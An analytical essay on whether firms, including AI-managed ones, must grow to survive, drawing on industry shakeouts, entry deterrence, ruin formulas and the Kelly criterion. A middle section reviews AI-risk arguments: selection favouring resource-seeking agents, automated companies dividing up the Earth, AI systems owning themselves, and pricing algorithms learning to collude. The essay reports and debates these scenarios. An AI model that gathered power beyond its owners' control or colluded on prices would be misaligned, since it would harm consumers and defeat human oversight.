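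An economist who calls a size efficient because firms of that size gained market share is reasoning in a circle if he then says they gained share because they were efficient. Large firms may have won business through political favors or by agreeing to shut out small ones. The economic historian Jeremy Atack warns that this way of inferring efficiency gives only descriptive estimates, even when its assumptions hold.

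An AI that only wanted its firm to survive might not care why large firms do better, as long as growing would give its firm the same advantage. But the survivor technique cannot show that it would. Suppose ten firms make 95,000 units each, and five of them grow to 105,000 because customers like their products. The share of output from firms making fewer than 100,000 units drops from 100 percent to 47.5 percent, although no firm has failed and size has not affected any firm's costs. *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale* (Giordano, 2003) accordingly treats survivor analysis and the study of individual firms' growth as separate subjects.

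An independent estimate of costs can resolve this circularity. Robert Rogers, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, applied the technique to large mills that make steel from raw ore. His results agreed with an earlier engineering study that put the minimum efficient scale at 6 million tons a year. A country that buys 30 million tons a year from such mills has room for five mills of that size. A newcomer planning a 1-million-ton mill of the same kind would have good reason to worry that it was too small to compete.

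Few industries resemble steel in making size a condition of survival. Stigler wrote in 1974 that if size were a great advantage, small companies would soon disappear. The business analysts at Tellusant point out that this has not happened. They add that if each industry had one best firm size, economic growth would produce more firms of that size, which has not happened either.

### Shakeouts in cars and tires

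In a shakeout, most firms in an industry disappear while its sales keep growing. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, counted 272 American carmakers in 1909 and 9 in 1941. General Motors and Ford made 38 percent of the industry's cars in 1911 and more than 60 percent in the 1920s. After 1930, they and Chrysler together made more than 80 percent.

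Klepper explains this with a model in which size has no effect on the cost of building a car. Its only benefit is that a large firm can spread research over more cars. A firm's profit is

*Π* = [*p* − *c* + *a g*(*r*)](*q* + Δ*q*) − *r* − *m*(Δ*q*)

where *p* is the price, *c* the common cost of a car, *q* last year's output and Δ*q* its growth. The firm spends *r* on research, which lowers its cost per car by *a g*(*r*), and *m*(Δ*q*) is the cost of growing. The firm pays for the research once, but the saving applies to every car.

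Suppose spending *r* dollars on research lowers the cost of a car by 0.01√*r* dollars. A firm that makes 10,000 cars earns the most by spending $2,500, which saves $0.50 a car. A firm that makes 100,000 cars earns the most by spending $250,000, which saves $5 a car. After both firms pay for their research, the large firm's cost is $2.25 a car lower. It uses the higher profit to grow, which makes research still more worthwhile the following year.

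In Klepper's model, the largest firms stay ahead even though rivals can copy every improvement for free after one period, because by then the largest firms have made new ones. The price falls until entry is unprofitable, then keeps falling until the smallest and least able firms leave. A late entrant cannot save itself by expanding quickly, because each additional unit of growth costs more than the last.

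The survival records fit this account. Carmakers that entered before 1905, between 1905 and 1909, and after 1909 closed at similar rates until they were about seven years old. After that, the earliest entrants lasted longest. But firms whose founders had run related businesses or worked for other carmakers outlasted inexperienced firms that entered at the same time, so skill may explain some of the apparent advantage of size.

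The tire industry went through a similar shakeout. Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, report that the number of American tire makers rose from 157 in 1917 to 278 in 1922, then fell to 122 by 1929 and 49 by 1950. Output kept growing until 1929. An average of 7.6 percent of firms left each year between 1905 and 1922, and 19.7 percent between 1922 and 1930. At the earlier rate, 53 percent of firms would last eight years, compared with 17 percent at the later rate.

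During these years, the cord tire replaced the fabric tire. It lasted longer, but it needed special machinery, and in 1917 only ten firms made it. By 1925, nearly all tires sold were cord tires. Buenstorf and Klepper studied 162 firms listed in a 1920 trade journal and found that those already making cord tires had a 52 percent lower yearly exit rate than the others.

Among tire makers that had adopted the cord, the largest firms had a 43 percent lower exit rate than the smallest. Size made little difference among firms that had not adopted it. The smallest cord makers had a 35 percent lower exit rate than the largest firms without the cord. These figures favor cord machinery over a second fabric-tire plant for a tire maker in 1920 with money for only one, although better-run firms may have adopted the cord sooner.

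Large tire makers did most of the industry's research. The five leading producers had about 66 percent of the market in the 1920s and received 81 percent of the patents that went to tire makers. *The Making of an Oligopoly* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) also links the survival of earlier and larger tire makers to technological change.

Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, instead attribute the shakeout to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine that an equipment supplier invented in 1916. In their theory, such an invention raises the most profitable size of a firm, and firms that cannot adapt leave the industry. This is closer to a pure "grow or die" story. But Buenstorf and Klepper found that tire makers received only six patents on rubber mixing before 1925. The supplier also sold the mixer in several sizes and helped buyers install it, so it is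 hard to see why so many firms would have failed to adapt.

Other industries may go through milder shakeouts. Jovanovic and MacDonald describe tires as a particularly dramatic example.

### Growing early to keep rivals out

If a market has room for only a few firms, a firm that grows before rivals arrive may discourage them from entering. In 1980 the economist Avinash Dixit worked out when this can succeed. A threat to flood the market is not credible if carrying it out would hurt the firm that made it. Machines that the firm has already paid for can make the threat credible, because using them costs little.

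Suppose the price is 100 minus total output. A unit of capacity costs 30, making a unit costs another 10, and a newcomer has to pay 150 to enter. If two firms build at the same time, each makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 400 before the entry cost. Now suppose one firm arrives first and builds 36 units of capacity. Since another unit costs it only 10 to make, it will use all 36 even if a rival appears. The rival's best option is then to make 12 units, which would earn it 144, less than the 150 it costs to enter. It stays out, and the first firm sells 36 units at a price of 64 and earns 864.

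With no threat of entry, the first firm would have made only 30 units and earned 900. It gives up 36 in profit to avoid sharing the market. As in Vega-Redondo's model, it has no reason to grow beyond the size that deters entry.

The strategy fails if the firm can resell its machines for what they cost, because it would then sell them as soon as a rival arrived. It also fails if entry costs less than 100. After a rival entered, the first firm would never use more than 40 units of capacity, so building more would not deter the rival, which could still earn 100 before paying for entry.

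### Getting big too fast

In Dixit's model, the first firm knows how much customers will buy. Sterman and colleagues instead simulated two firms that have to guess demand for a new product on a 70 percent learning curve. The aggressive firm cuts its price and builds enough capacity for at least 80 percent of the market. The conservative firm aims for half, and accepts less if it expects excess capacity. Word of mouth makes sales boom, but once most customers own the product, sales fall to replacement purchases. Sales peak after about 20 years in the slow version of the market and 6 in the fast one.

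The table shows each firm's profit over 40 years in billions of dollars, discounted at 4 percent a year. In the rows with a delay, capacity takes an average of one year to adjust.

| Market | Both aggressive | Aggressive against conservative | Conservative against aggressive | Both conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no delay | 3.2 each | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.8 each |
| Slow, with delay | −7.0 each | 4.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 each |
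| Fast, no delay | 6.5 each | 9.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 each |
| Fast, with delay | −19.7 each | −1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 each |

With no delay, a firm does better by being aggressive whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both held back. This prisoner's dilemma is the model's closest case to "grow or die". In a fast market with a delay, the conservative plan is better whatever the rival does.

In Sterman and colleagues' figures for the slow market with a delay, a firm that faces an aggressive rival earns $0.9 billion if it yields and loses $7 billion if it fights. Aggression pays only against a rival that gives way, so this is a game of chicken, although they call this market, too, a prisoner's dilemma. An AI-run firm in such a market should therefore expand only if it has reason to think its rivals will not. If they have already built their plants, it would do better to accept a smaller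 share.

The losses come from forecasts that assume recent growth will continue. Suppose total market sales rose by 50 percent last year to 100,000 units. A firm that expects the market to reach 150,000 next year and wants 80 percent of it builds capacity for 120,000. If the market falls to 90,000, the firm sells only 72,000 units even if it wins its 80 percent, leaving two-fifths of its capacity idle. If its rival followed the same plan, the two firms would have built capacity for 240,000 units in a market of 90,000.

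In the fast-market simulation, the aggressive firm gained the cost advantage it sought, ending with unit costs 57 percent below its rival's. It still lost money because it had built plants to serve customers who had already bought.

Sterman and colleagues compare this to JDS Uniphase, which made equipment for fiber-optic networks and had few serious rivals. It expanded rapidly in the late 1990s, but orders still came in faster than it could fill them. When demand collapsed, the company cut more than 23,000 jobs, 81 percent of its workforce, and lost roughly $60 billion between 2001 and 2003.

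Aggressive expansion is safer for a firm that can build faster. When Sterman and colleagues halved the building delay to six months, the aggressive plan remained better until word of mouth was almost 50 percent stronger than the previous limit. They also write that a steeper learning curve makes aggression riskier because falling prices speed up the boom, but the sensitivity figures in their manuscript indicate the opposite. The learning curve's effect is therefore too uncertain to guide a firm.

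The model leaves out bankruptcy, which makes aggression look safer than it is. A firm that would have come out ahead after 40 years may run out of cash when the boom ends. Sterman and colleagues suggest that a cautious firm let its rivals overexpand and buy them cheaply when they fail. The cautious firm would need reserves to do that, so the solvency view's advice can be useful even where scale matters.

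Firms can also be wrong about whether scale economies exist. According to *Limits to Growth in the New Economy* (Oliva, Sterman and Giese, 2003), many online businesses priced low and advertised heavily because they believed their markets favored early and large sellers.

### Small firms beside giants

Brewing has large economies of scale, and the number of American breweries fell from several hundred in the 1930s to fewer than 100 around 1980. Since then, thousands of small breweries have opened, although the largest companies still sell most of the beer.

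In 1985, the sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed an explanation for such cases that he called resource partitioning. Large firms with scale economies compete for the middle of the market, where most customers are. As they drive out medium-sized firms that had served other tastes, they leave room at the edges for specialists. A more concentrated market can therefore have more small firms.

A specialist still has a minimum efficient scale, but it does not have to match a large producer's costs. Suppose a large brewer sells beer at $1 a bottle, and a brewery with 5,000 regular customers needs $2.50 a bottle to cover its costs. If 2 percent of a region's million drinkers will pay $3 for something different, the region has room for four such breweries. This is the same calculation as before, with the size of the niche in place of the whole market.

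Growth could even hurt a small brewery. In a 2000 article on microbreweries, Carroll and Anand Swaminathan argued that many craft drinkers care who makes their beer and how, and distrust beer from mass producers. A small brewery that builds a large plant risks losing these customers and then having to compete with mass producers on price. An AI told to keep the brewery in business would therefore have a reason to keep it small.

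Niches can close, however. Buenstorf and Klepper describe how the number of American laser makers rose for 35 years, apparently because different customers needed different kinds of lasers, which required different knowledge. Then a new kind of laser began to serve several groups of customers, and about half the producers disappeared within ten years. The cord tire also began as a niche product, for trucks, before it took over the whole market. A small firm is safest where its customers want something that a large rival cannot add to its main product.

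### Signs of a grow-or-die market

An AI manager can check its own market for several of these conditions, for example by looking at prices. If larger rivals make money at prices below the firm's own cost because of their volume rather than better methods, the firm probably needs to grow. If a small rival has been profitable for years, size is unlikely to be a condition of survival.

Firm exits are easier to interpret alongside industry sales. When small firms close in large numbers while the industry's sales rise, as tire makers did after 1922, scale or technology is a likely cause. When sales are falling too, the cause may be a lack of customers. The AI should also ask whether one research project or advertising campaign can serve the whole market, and whether customers see much difference between products. If one product suits nearly everyone, a small firm has few niches where it can avoid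 competing directly with larger firms.

Even in such a market, growth may come too late. The example firm would have to triple its sales to reach 300,000 units, and if two rivals already serve a market of 600,000, there is no room for a third firm of that size. Its owners might do better to find a niche or sell the company while it is still worth something, though only about 6 percent of carmakers left the industry through a merger or a sale to another carmaker.

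### How AI tools change the efficient size

AI tools could make small firms more viable or less viable, depending on how firms pay for them. Suppose the example firm can replace $200,000 of its fixed costs with an AI service that charges $1 per unit. At 100,000 units, its cost per unit falls from $9 to $8. A rival that makes 300,000 units wouldn't switch, because its cost per unit would rise from $7 to $7.33. The gap between the two firms' costs per unit therefore shrinks from $2 to $1.

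Now suppose the tool costs 600,000 dollars a year to build and maintain, and cuts variable costs by 3 dollars a unit. It saves money only for a firm that makes more than 200,000 units a year. The large firm's cost falls to 6 dollars a unit. The small firm's would rise to 12, so it does without the tool, and the cost gap between the firms widens from 2 dollars to 3.

Earlier technology seems to have worked more like the second case. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) found in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* that the largest American companies' share of assets and sales has risen persistently over the past century. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology. Large firms may also have more money to spend on technology, so this does not prove that technology caused the change. Industries where concentration rose more also grew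 faster, which suggests that the large firms were not merely shutting out competitors.

Their data come from before the current generation of AI tools, many of which a small firm can rent by the month. Large firms can rent the same tools, however, so cheap access alone would not lower the minimum efficient scale. A better test would apply Stigler's technique to industries that adopted AI early and compare them with similar industries that adopted it late. If small firms gained share only in the industries that adopted AI early, AI probably made size less important. If they lost share there, an AI-run firm would have more reason to grow.

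## Whether AI management would strengthen the pressure to grow

AI tools change a firm's costs. An AI that runs the whole firm could also change how quickly the firm's rivals grow and how long they last. Several writers on AI risk expect competition among AI-run firms to be much harsher than it is today. They rely mostly on reasoning and invented scenarios, not on records of actual firms.

### From competition to resources

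Hendrycks (2023) makes the most general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents could meet all three, since companies want agents for different jobs, developers build new agents from old ones, and buyers copy the agents that work best. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior, meaning that an agent spreads itself at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

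In a story he calls hypothetical, companies delegate more and more to AI because it is cheaper, until AI controls bank accounts and can hire and fire people. Companies that refuse to delegate lose to those that do. Agents that gain resources and influence do their assigned tasks better, so people adopt them more widely.

But Hendrycks writes about the survival of AI agents, not of firms. If 10,000 small firms rent the same model, the model has spread widely even though no firm has grown. A firm can also outlive its AI managers by replacing them. So even if selection favors agents that gather resources, the market won't necessarily remove firms that don't.

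*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which management software becomes so good that companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Competitive pressure keeps eliminating slower methods of production, no matter which company automates first. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front.

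In his fastest story, automated organizations build factories that each produce five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week. Three of these organizations divide up the Earth and expand as fast as they can, in case they later go to war. They gather resources because of the threat of force, not because they might lose customers. The companies in the stories also aim, loosely, at "maximizing production", so growth is already part of their mandate.

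Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that give AI more control. A company can replicate an AI worker for the price of the computing, while a human expert needs years of training, so they expect investors to prefer firms that rely on AI. If AI systems also use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than people do, they can outbid people for those resources. The paper cites some data, including that labor has received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, but its claim that AI will end this is a forecast.

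In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to the advantages of being digital. A company can copy, merge and scale its AI workers, so Patel expects fully automated firms to grow and improve in ways that human firms cannot. This would make growth easier, but whether it would also make growth necessary depends on what rivals do with the same ability.

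All these arguments are about a pressure to automate, not a pressure to grow. A firm with 1,000 customers can hand its management to an AI and still have 1,000 customers. AI management would support the growth view only if it made size more useful, or let growing rivals more quickly raise the standard a firm must meet to survive.

### Exact copies

AI management might strengthen the pressure to grow by copying successful routines without loss. Suppose a chain's best branch has a productivity of 1.2, against 1.0 at rival firms, and each new branch learns from the one before but reproduces only 80 percent of its advantage. The fifth copy has a productivity of about 1.07 and the tenth about 1.02, so the chain's average advantage shrinks as it grows. In the Price equation, this appears as a decline within firms that offsets selection between them. If an AI runs the branches and the chain copies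 it exactly, all of them could reach 1.2.

This assumes the whole advantage comes from the AI. If half of it comes from the best branch's location, exact copies elsewhere reach only 1.1.

Exact copying also repeats mistakes. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, that copies of one agent may make the same errors at the same time. They point to the 2010 Flash Crash, when about $1 trillion of value disappeared within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse. Suppose a chain has 100 human branch managers, each with an independent 2 percent chance of signing a ruinous lease. The chain can expect to lose two branches. If 100 copies of one AI run the branches instead and all make the same choice, the chain has a 2 percent chance of losing every branch. The average loss is the same, but only the AI-run chain is likely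 to need large reserves to survive such a mistake.

Market selection also works only if firms keep their rules for some time, as Winter pointed out. Human firms often struggle to change their rules, which gives selection time to work. An AI-run firm might switch to a better model in an afternoon. It would then stop falling behind its rival without having grown.

Speed could also strengthen or weaken the pressure to grow. Hendrycks expects many generations of AI to pass in minutes, but a better decision affects a market only when customers respond to it. In the earlier example, a firm growing 10 percent a year took 31 years to reach 95 percent of its market against a rival that did not grow. If AI management raised the firm's growth to 40 percent a year, it would take about nine years. The rival's share would fall from 50 percent to 16 percent in the first five years, rather than to 38 percent.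 An AI running that rival on a five-year mandate would have much less time to find a response, though it could also find one faster.

### How quickly a firm can grow

Penrose, who criticized Alchian's comparison with natural selection, also proposed a limit on how fast firms can grow, though not on how large they can become. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), she argued that new managers become fully useful only after working with the existing ones, who have little time to spare from running the business. If each experienced manager can train one newcomer every four years, the firm's management can at most double in four years, which is about 19 percent a year, however many orders the firm has.

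A firm could copy an AI manager already familiar with its business and put the copy to work at once without further training, so the firm's growth might depend only on money and customers.

Hadfield and Koh ask why one big firm doesn't make everything. Economists have answered that large organizations are hard to coordinate and lose information, and that employees don't always do what the owners want. Hadfield and Koh write that these obstacles "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to give them no reason to shirk.

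Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms can merge or split up. As the cost of organizing a firm falls, the economy changes suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across industries. But Hadfield and Koh also stress that nobody can be sure what goals an AI agent is pursuing. A company with 10,000 agents might spend as much on checking them as it used to spend on supervising people, which would again limit its size.

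If Penrose's limit loosens, a firm's rivals can take its customers sooner. But the firm also has less reason to expand ahead of demand, because if it can add managers in a day, it can wait for orders before spending its cash on growth. In an industry like the car industry Klepper studied, easier growth would let the leaders expand faster, but it would also give latecomers a better chance of catching up.

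### Firms without a payroll

Salaries make up part of the example firm's 300,000 dollars in fixed costs. Suppose an AI replaces 200,000 dollars of salaries at a cost of 50,000. Rivals do the same, and prices fall by 15 percent, so the firm still makes an average profit of 100,000 dollars, now on sales of 850,000. If it loses half its customers for a year, it loses 25,000 dollars, compared with 100,000 before the AI replaced those salaries.

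If changes in the number of units sold cause all the swings in the firm's profit, the standard deviation of profit falls from 300,000 dollars to 187,500. With 200,000 dollars in reserve, the firm's chance of eventual ruin falls from 64 percent to 32 percent, even though it hasn't grown or saved more. Much of this benefit disappears if the AI brings a large fixed cost of its own, such as a long lease on servers.

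Badly run firms would also last longer, which weakens selection. A human owner may close a struggling firm to take a better job, as some of the Barclays owners may have done, but an AI manager has no other job to take. Weak firms that keep selling can hold prices down for everyone else. The example firm might therefore face less danger from a bad year but more years of thin profits.

### Who does the selecting

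In *The Selfish Machine*, philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that selection does not necessarily make AI systems selfish. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have often produced gentle and obedient dogs. In their view, the traits that spread depend on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication because human developers still decide which systems to build, release and abandon. Developers also borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection.

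Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since some people breed dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, Boudry's reply to a newer paper on AI that can evolve, again treats control over reproduction as decisive.

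Owners and investors choose which AI managers spread, and they may want growth. Suppose half of a group of firms have aggressive AI managers that grow by 20 percent a year but have a 15 percent chance of failing each year. The other half have cautious managers that grow by 5 percent and have a 5 percent chance of failing. After a year, the fastest-growing survivors all have aggressive managers. If every owner then switches to an aggressive manager, the yearly failure rate rises from 10 percent to 15. In this example, growth-seeking AI spreads because owners pick it, even though it makes their firms less likely to survive.

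Owners can also take profits out, limit the firm's size, or close it while it is still profitable. How long they keep this power depends partly on the law. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways of making AI agents accountable. The law could require someone to register each agent and answer for what it does, or it could make the agent a legal person with assets of its own that a court could seize.

An AI that owned its assets might have no owners to pay, so it could reinvest everything it earned. It could then outgrow even a more profitable firm that paid out much of its profit. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves. If many did, firms that paid their owners would shrink as a share of the economy, but they would have to change only if the extra competition made them unprofitable.

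### The same AI at every firm

If rivals can rent the same models, a better AI gives no firm a lasting advantage. The first to adopt it earns more for a while, then the others follow and prices fall. Firms also become more alike, so selection has less effect. If AI halves the productivity gap between two firms and the gap in their growth shrinks in proportion, selection raises the market's average productivity by only about a quarter as much as before.

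However, firms that are alike can still push each other to expand. Rivals that rent the same AI and sell the same product have nearly equal costs, which Vega-Redondo's model of imitation requires. But a capable AI would be less likely to imitate blindly, since it should understand that its own extra output lowers the price.

Evidence on pricing software suggests that AI management would weaken competition. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and a study of German gas stations that found similar behavior outside the laboratory. In the earlier market with two firms, firms that colluded perfectly would each make 22.5 units instead of 30 and earn 1,012.50 instead of 900, so AI managers that learned to collude would have a reason to limit output. However, these studies covered software that sets prices, and an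 AI that also decides on investment may behave differently.

Firms that start with the same model may diverge. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which AI agents generate data as they work, the data improves them, and the firm copies the improvement to all its agents. A firm that handles 300,000 orders a year would have three times as much data to learn from as one that handles 100,000. This would supply the missing step in "grow or die", because size itself would improve performance, as in learning by doing.

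Hadfield and Koh present this as a possibility and have not measured it. Data used only to make predictions brings diminishing returns, but they expect data that improves how agents do their work to keep its value longer. It also matters who keeps the data. If the company that supplies the AI learns from all its customers and improves the model for everyone, a small firm benefits from its larger rivals' orders, but if each firm keeps its own data, the small firm falls behind. The example firm's need to grow could therefore depend on the data terms in its supplier's contract.

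### Ovens, customers and electricity

A firm that copies its AI manager to run a new branch still has to buy equipment for that branch, such as a second oven. Suppose the example firm wants to open new branches that cost 150,000 dollars each, including 20,000 to train a manager. Using an AI manager removes the training cost, so each branch costs 130,000. With its 200,000 dollars, the firm can still open only one branch.

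A growing firm also needs customers. JDS Uniphase's losses came from a collapse in demand, and faster managers would not have kept its factories busy. AI could make such gluts worse. If ten firms rent the same model and it forecasts the same boom for each, each may build enough capacity for a third of the market. Together they could supply more than three times what customers want.

When managers are no longer scarce, firms may compete more directly for the resources that are still scarce. A firm can run a training program without taking anything from its rivals, but when it acquires a plot of land or a connection to the power grid, its rivals can't use it. This competition is a more plausible reason for AI-run firms to gather resources than a general drive to expand. A firm that expects an electricity shortage has a reason to secure a supply before others do. But it needs only enough for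 its own work, and a long-term contract may serve it as well as owning a power station.

People may also resist. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that strengthens the trend toward AI. He expects people to reinterpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, which could slow or reverse the trend. He also thinks physical and energy limits will almost certainly apply to future AI. If large automated companies attracted the most boycotts and regulation, growth could endanger them.

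Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička takes his examples from the history of technology and says they are mainly illustrations. The examples make resistance more plausible but don't show that it would succeed.

### What data would show the effect

These mechanisms would leave different traces in records of firms. The table gives the likely result if each one dominated.

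| Main effect of AI management | Entry of new firms | Exit | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms copy good routines exactly | Little change | Less productive firms close sooner | Rises |
| All firms use the same model | Rises | Depends less on the quality of management | Little change |
| Firms need less payroll | Rises | Falls, especially in slumps | Changes slowly |
| Each firm's AI learns from its own data | Falls | Small firms close more often | Rises |

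Rising concentration alone would prove little, because exact copying and private data would both produce it, and mergers or ordinary economies of scale could too. Researchers would have to check which firms were closing. If unproductive firms of every size closed sooner in industries that adopted AI management early, selection on quality has probably become stronger. If small firms closed more often even when they were as productive as large ones, size itself has probably become more important to survival.

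Researchers could test for a growth imperative directly by comparing AI-run firms that have similar profits and reserves, some of which could not expand for an outside reason, such as a long wait for a grid connection. If the firms that could not expand closed more often, growth probably protected the others. If the difference in closure rates was larger than among similar firms with human managers, AI management had strengthened the pressure to grow.

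Such a study would need many firms. Suppose 14 percent of the firms that could not expand closed in a year, compared with 10 percent of those that could. Chance alone could easily produce that gap with 100 firms in each group, but would rarely do so with 1,000. Researchers would also need tax or bank records, because employment statistics can miss firms that have no staff.

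## Working out when growth is the best plan

An AI manager has to decide whether to expand before anyone has run such a study. It can start by putting the firm's figures into the ruin formula, exp(−2*mx*/*s*²), where *m* is the average yearly profit, *s* its standard deviation and *x* the cash reserve.

### Doubling the example firm

With $200,000 in reserve, the example firm has a 64 percent chance of eventual ruin if it stays the same size and its owners take no money out. Suppose the AI can spend $100,000 of the reserve to raise sales from 100,000 to 200,000 units a year, and that the new customers arrive immediately.

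Average profit rises to 200,000 dollars if fixed costs double along with everything else, and to 500,000 dollars if scale economies keep fixed costs at 300,000 dollars.

The risk depends on who the new customers are. If they cut their orders in the same years as the old customers, the standard deviation doubles to $600,000. If the two groups' orders vary independently, a bad year for one will often be a decent year for the other, and the standard deviation rises only to about $424,000.

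| Plan | Average profit | Standard deviation | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same size | $100,000 | $300,000 | 64% |
| Double, no scale economies, sales move together | $200,000 | $600,000 | 89% |
| Double, no scale economies, independent sales | $200,000 | $424,000 | 80% |
| Double, scale economies, sales move together | $500,000 | $600,000 | 76% |
| Double, scale economies, independent sales | $500,000 | $424,000 | 57% |

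Doubling makes the firm safer only if it has both scale economies and independent sales. A fivefold rise in profit is not enough on its own, because the larger firm has bigger losses in its bad years and half as much cash to cover them.

Suppose rivals permanently cut their price from 10 dollars to 8.80 and the firm has to match them. The cut takes 120,000 dollars a year from its profit at the old volume and 240,000 at the doubled volume. If the firm stays the same size, it loses 20,000 dollars a year on average and is certain to be ruined. Doubling with scale economies is the better plan, although ruin is still likely. The firm then earns 260,000 dollars a year on average, and its chance of ruin is 75 percent if sales are independent or 87 percent if they move together.

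Without scale economies, doubling in size only makes the firm fail sooner. The larger firm loses 40,000 dollars a year and has 100,000 in the bank, so it lasts two and a half years on average, compared with ten years if it had not grown. In this example, "grow or die" holds only when rivals have made survival harder and a larger firm has lower costs.

### The condition for growth to help

The formula implies a general condition: growth makes a firm safer when it raises *mx*/*s*². If *m*′, *x*′ and *s*′ are the values after expansion, and the firm is profitable to begin with, the condition is

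*m*′/*m* > (*x*/*x*′) × (*s*′²/*s*²)

Doubling the example firm's size halves its reserve, so *x*/*x*′ is 2. If old and new sales move exactly together, the variance *s*² quadruples, and profit has to rise more than eightfold, to above 800,000 dollars, to make the firm safer. If they are independent, the variance only doubles, and profit has to exceed 400,000 dollars. With scale economies, profit reaches 500,000 dollars, which makes the firm safer if the correlation between old and new sales is below 0.25 (0 means independent and 1 means they move exactly together).

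The same condition applies to spending that doesn't make the firm bigger. If the AI spent the 100,000 dollars on software that cut costs by 150,000 a year, average profit would rise to 250,000 and would swing no more than before. The chance of ruin would be 57 percent, the same as in the best case of doubling, even though doubling adds 400,000 dollars to profit. After the price cut, the chance of ruin would be 75 percent under either plan.

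How much the firm expands can matter more than whether it expands at all. Suppose it can buy any amount of capacity at a dollar per unit, it has scale economies, and its old and new sales move together. Doubling raises its chance of ruin to 76 percent, but expanding by 20 percent lowers it to 61 percent, the lowest it can reach. Any expansion of less than 50 percent is better than none, and any larger one is worse. After the price cut, the best expansion is about 58 percent, which leaves an 84 percent chance of ruin. Competition therefore pushes this firm to grow more than it otherwise would, though not to double.

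These figures assume that the customers come. If they don't, the firm has spent half its reserve, still earns $100,000 a year, and has an 80 percent chance of ruin. In the best case of doubling, growth is therefore a better plan than staying the same size only if the AI is at least 70 percent sure of finding the customers.

### Waiting, borrowing and bad estimates

So far the AI has had to choose at the start whether to double. If it can still double later, it can save first. With scale economies and independent sales, doubling at once leaves a 57 percent chance of ruin, but waiting until the reserve reaches about $350,000 lowers it to 50 percent. If sales move together, doubling is safer than staying small only once the reserve exceeds $500,000. The best time to double is then when the reserve reaches about $850,000, but the firm's chance of ruin is still 63 percent, barely lower than if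 it never doubles. Waiting helps less after the price cut, because a firm that loses money on average can build a larger reserve only by luck.

The case for growth also depends on whether the firm can undo it. *A mixed singular/switching control problem for a dividend policy* (2008) analyzes when a firm should postpone dividends and use its cash reserve to pay for a new technology, given that it can later switch back to the old one. A lease that the firm can cancel after six months puts less of its reserve at risk than a purchase at the same price.

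The ruin formula also assumes that the firm can't borrow. *Numerical approximation of a cash-constrained firm value with investment opportunities* (Pierre, Villeneuve and Warin, 2016) models a firm that can expand and contract repeatedly and has a credit line secured on its assets. The firm can borrow up to its cash plus the resale value of its equipment, minus selling costs, and it goes bankrupt when it reaches that limit. If the example firm's new assets would resell for 80,000 of the 100,000 dollars they cost, it could borrow 80,000 against them in an emergency. Its cushion after doubling would be 180,000 dollars instead of 100,000. With scale economies and sales that move together, its chance of ruin would fall from 76 to 61 percent, ignoring interest. Equipment that is easy to resell is therefore much safer to buy than advertising, which has no resale value.

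The formula's least realistic assumption may be that the AI knows *m* and *s*, and that they never change. If a firm's yearly profits average 100,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 300,000, the average of nine years' profits has a standard error of 100,000. After nine years, the AI could not confidently tell this firm from one that breaks even. By the time it had enough data, the market would probably have changed. The AI should therefore base its estimates partly on things it can observe more precisely, such as unit costs and signed orders.

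### How fast to grow

A firm that keeps reinvesting has to decide over and over how much of its capital to put at risk. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, solved this problem for a gambler who bets the same fraction *f* of his money each time. At even odds, with a chance *p* of winning, his money grows in the long run at the rate

*G* = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

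per round. The logarithms appear because gains and losses multiply: a 40 percent gain followed by a 40 percent loss leaves 1.4 × 0.6 = 84 percent of the original sum. The growth rate is highest when *p*/(1 + *f*) equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20 percent.

The table follows a gambler who starts with 200,000 dollars and wins 60 of 100 rounds.

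| Share staked | Average return per round | Compound growth per round | Money after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $900,000 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $1,500,000 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $157,000 |
| 100% | 20% | −100% | $0 |

Staking 40 percent doubles the average return, but most gamblers who do it lose money. The average is high because a few very lucky ones become enormously rich. Kelly pointed out that staking everything maximizes expected wealth, yet a gambler who does so indefinitely is certain to go broke.
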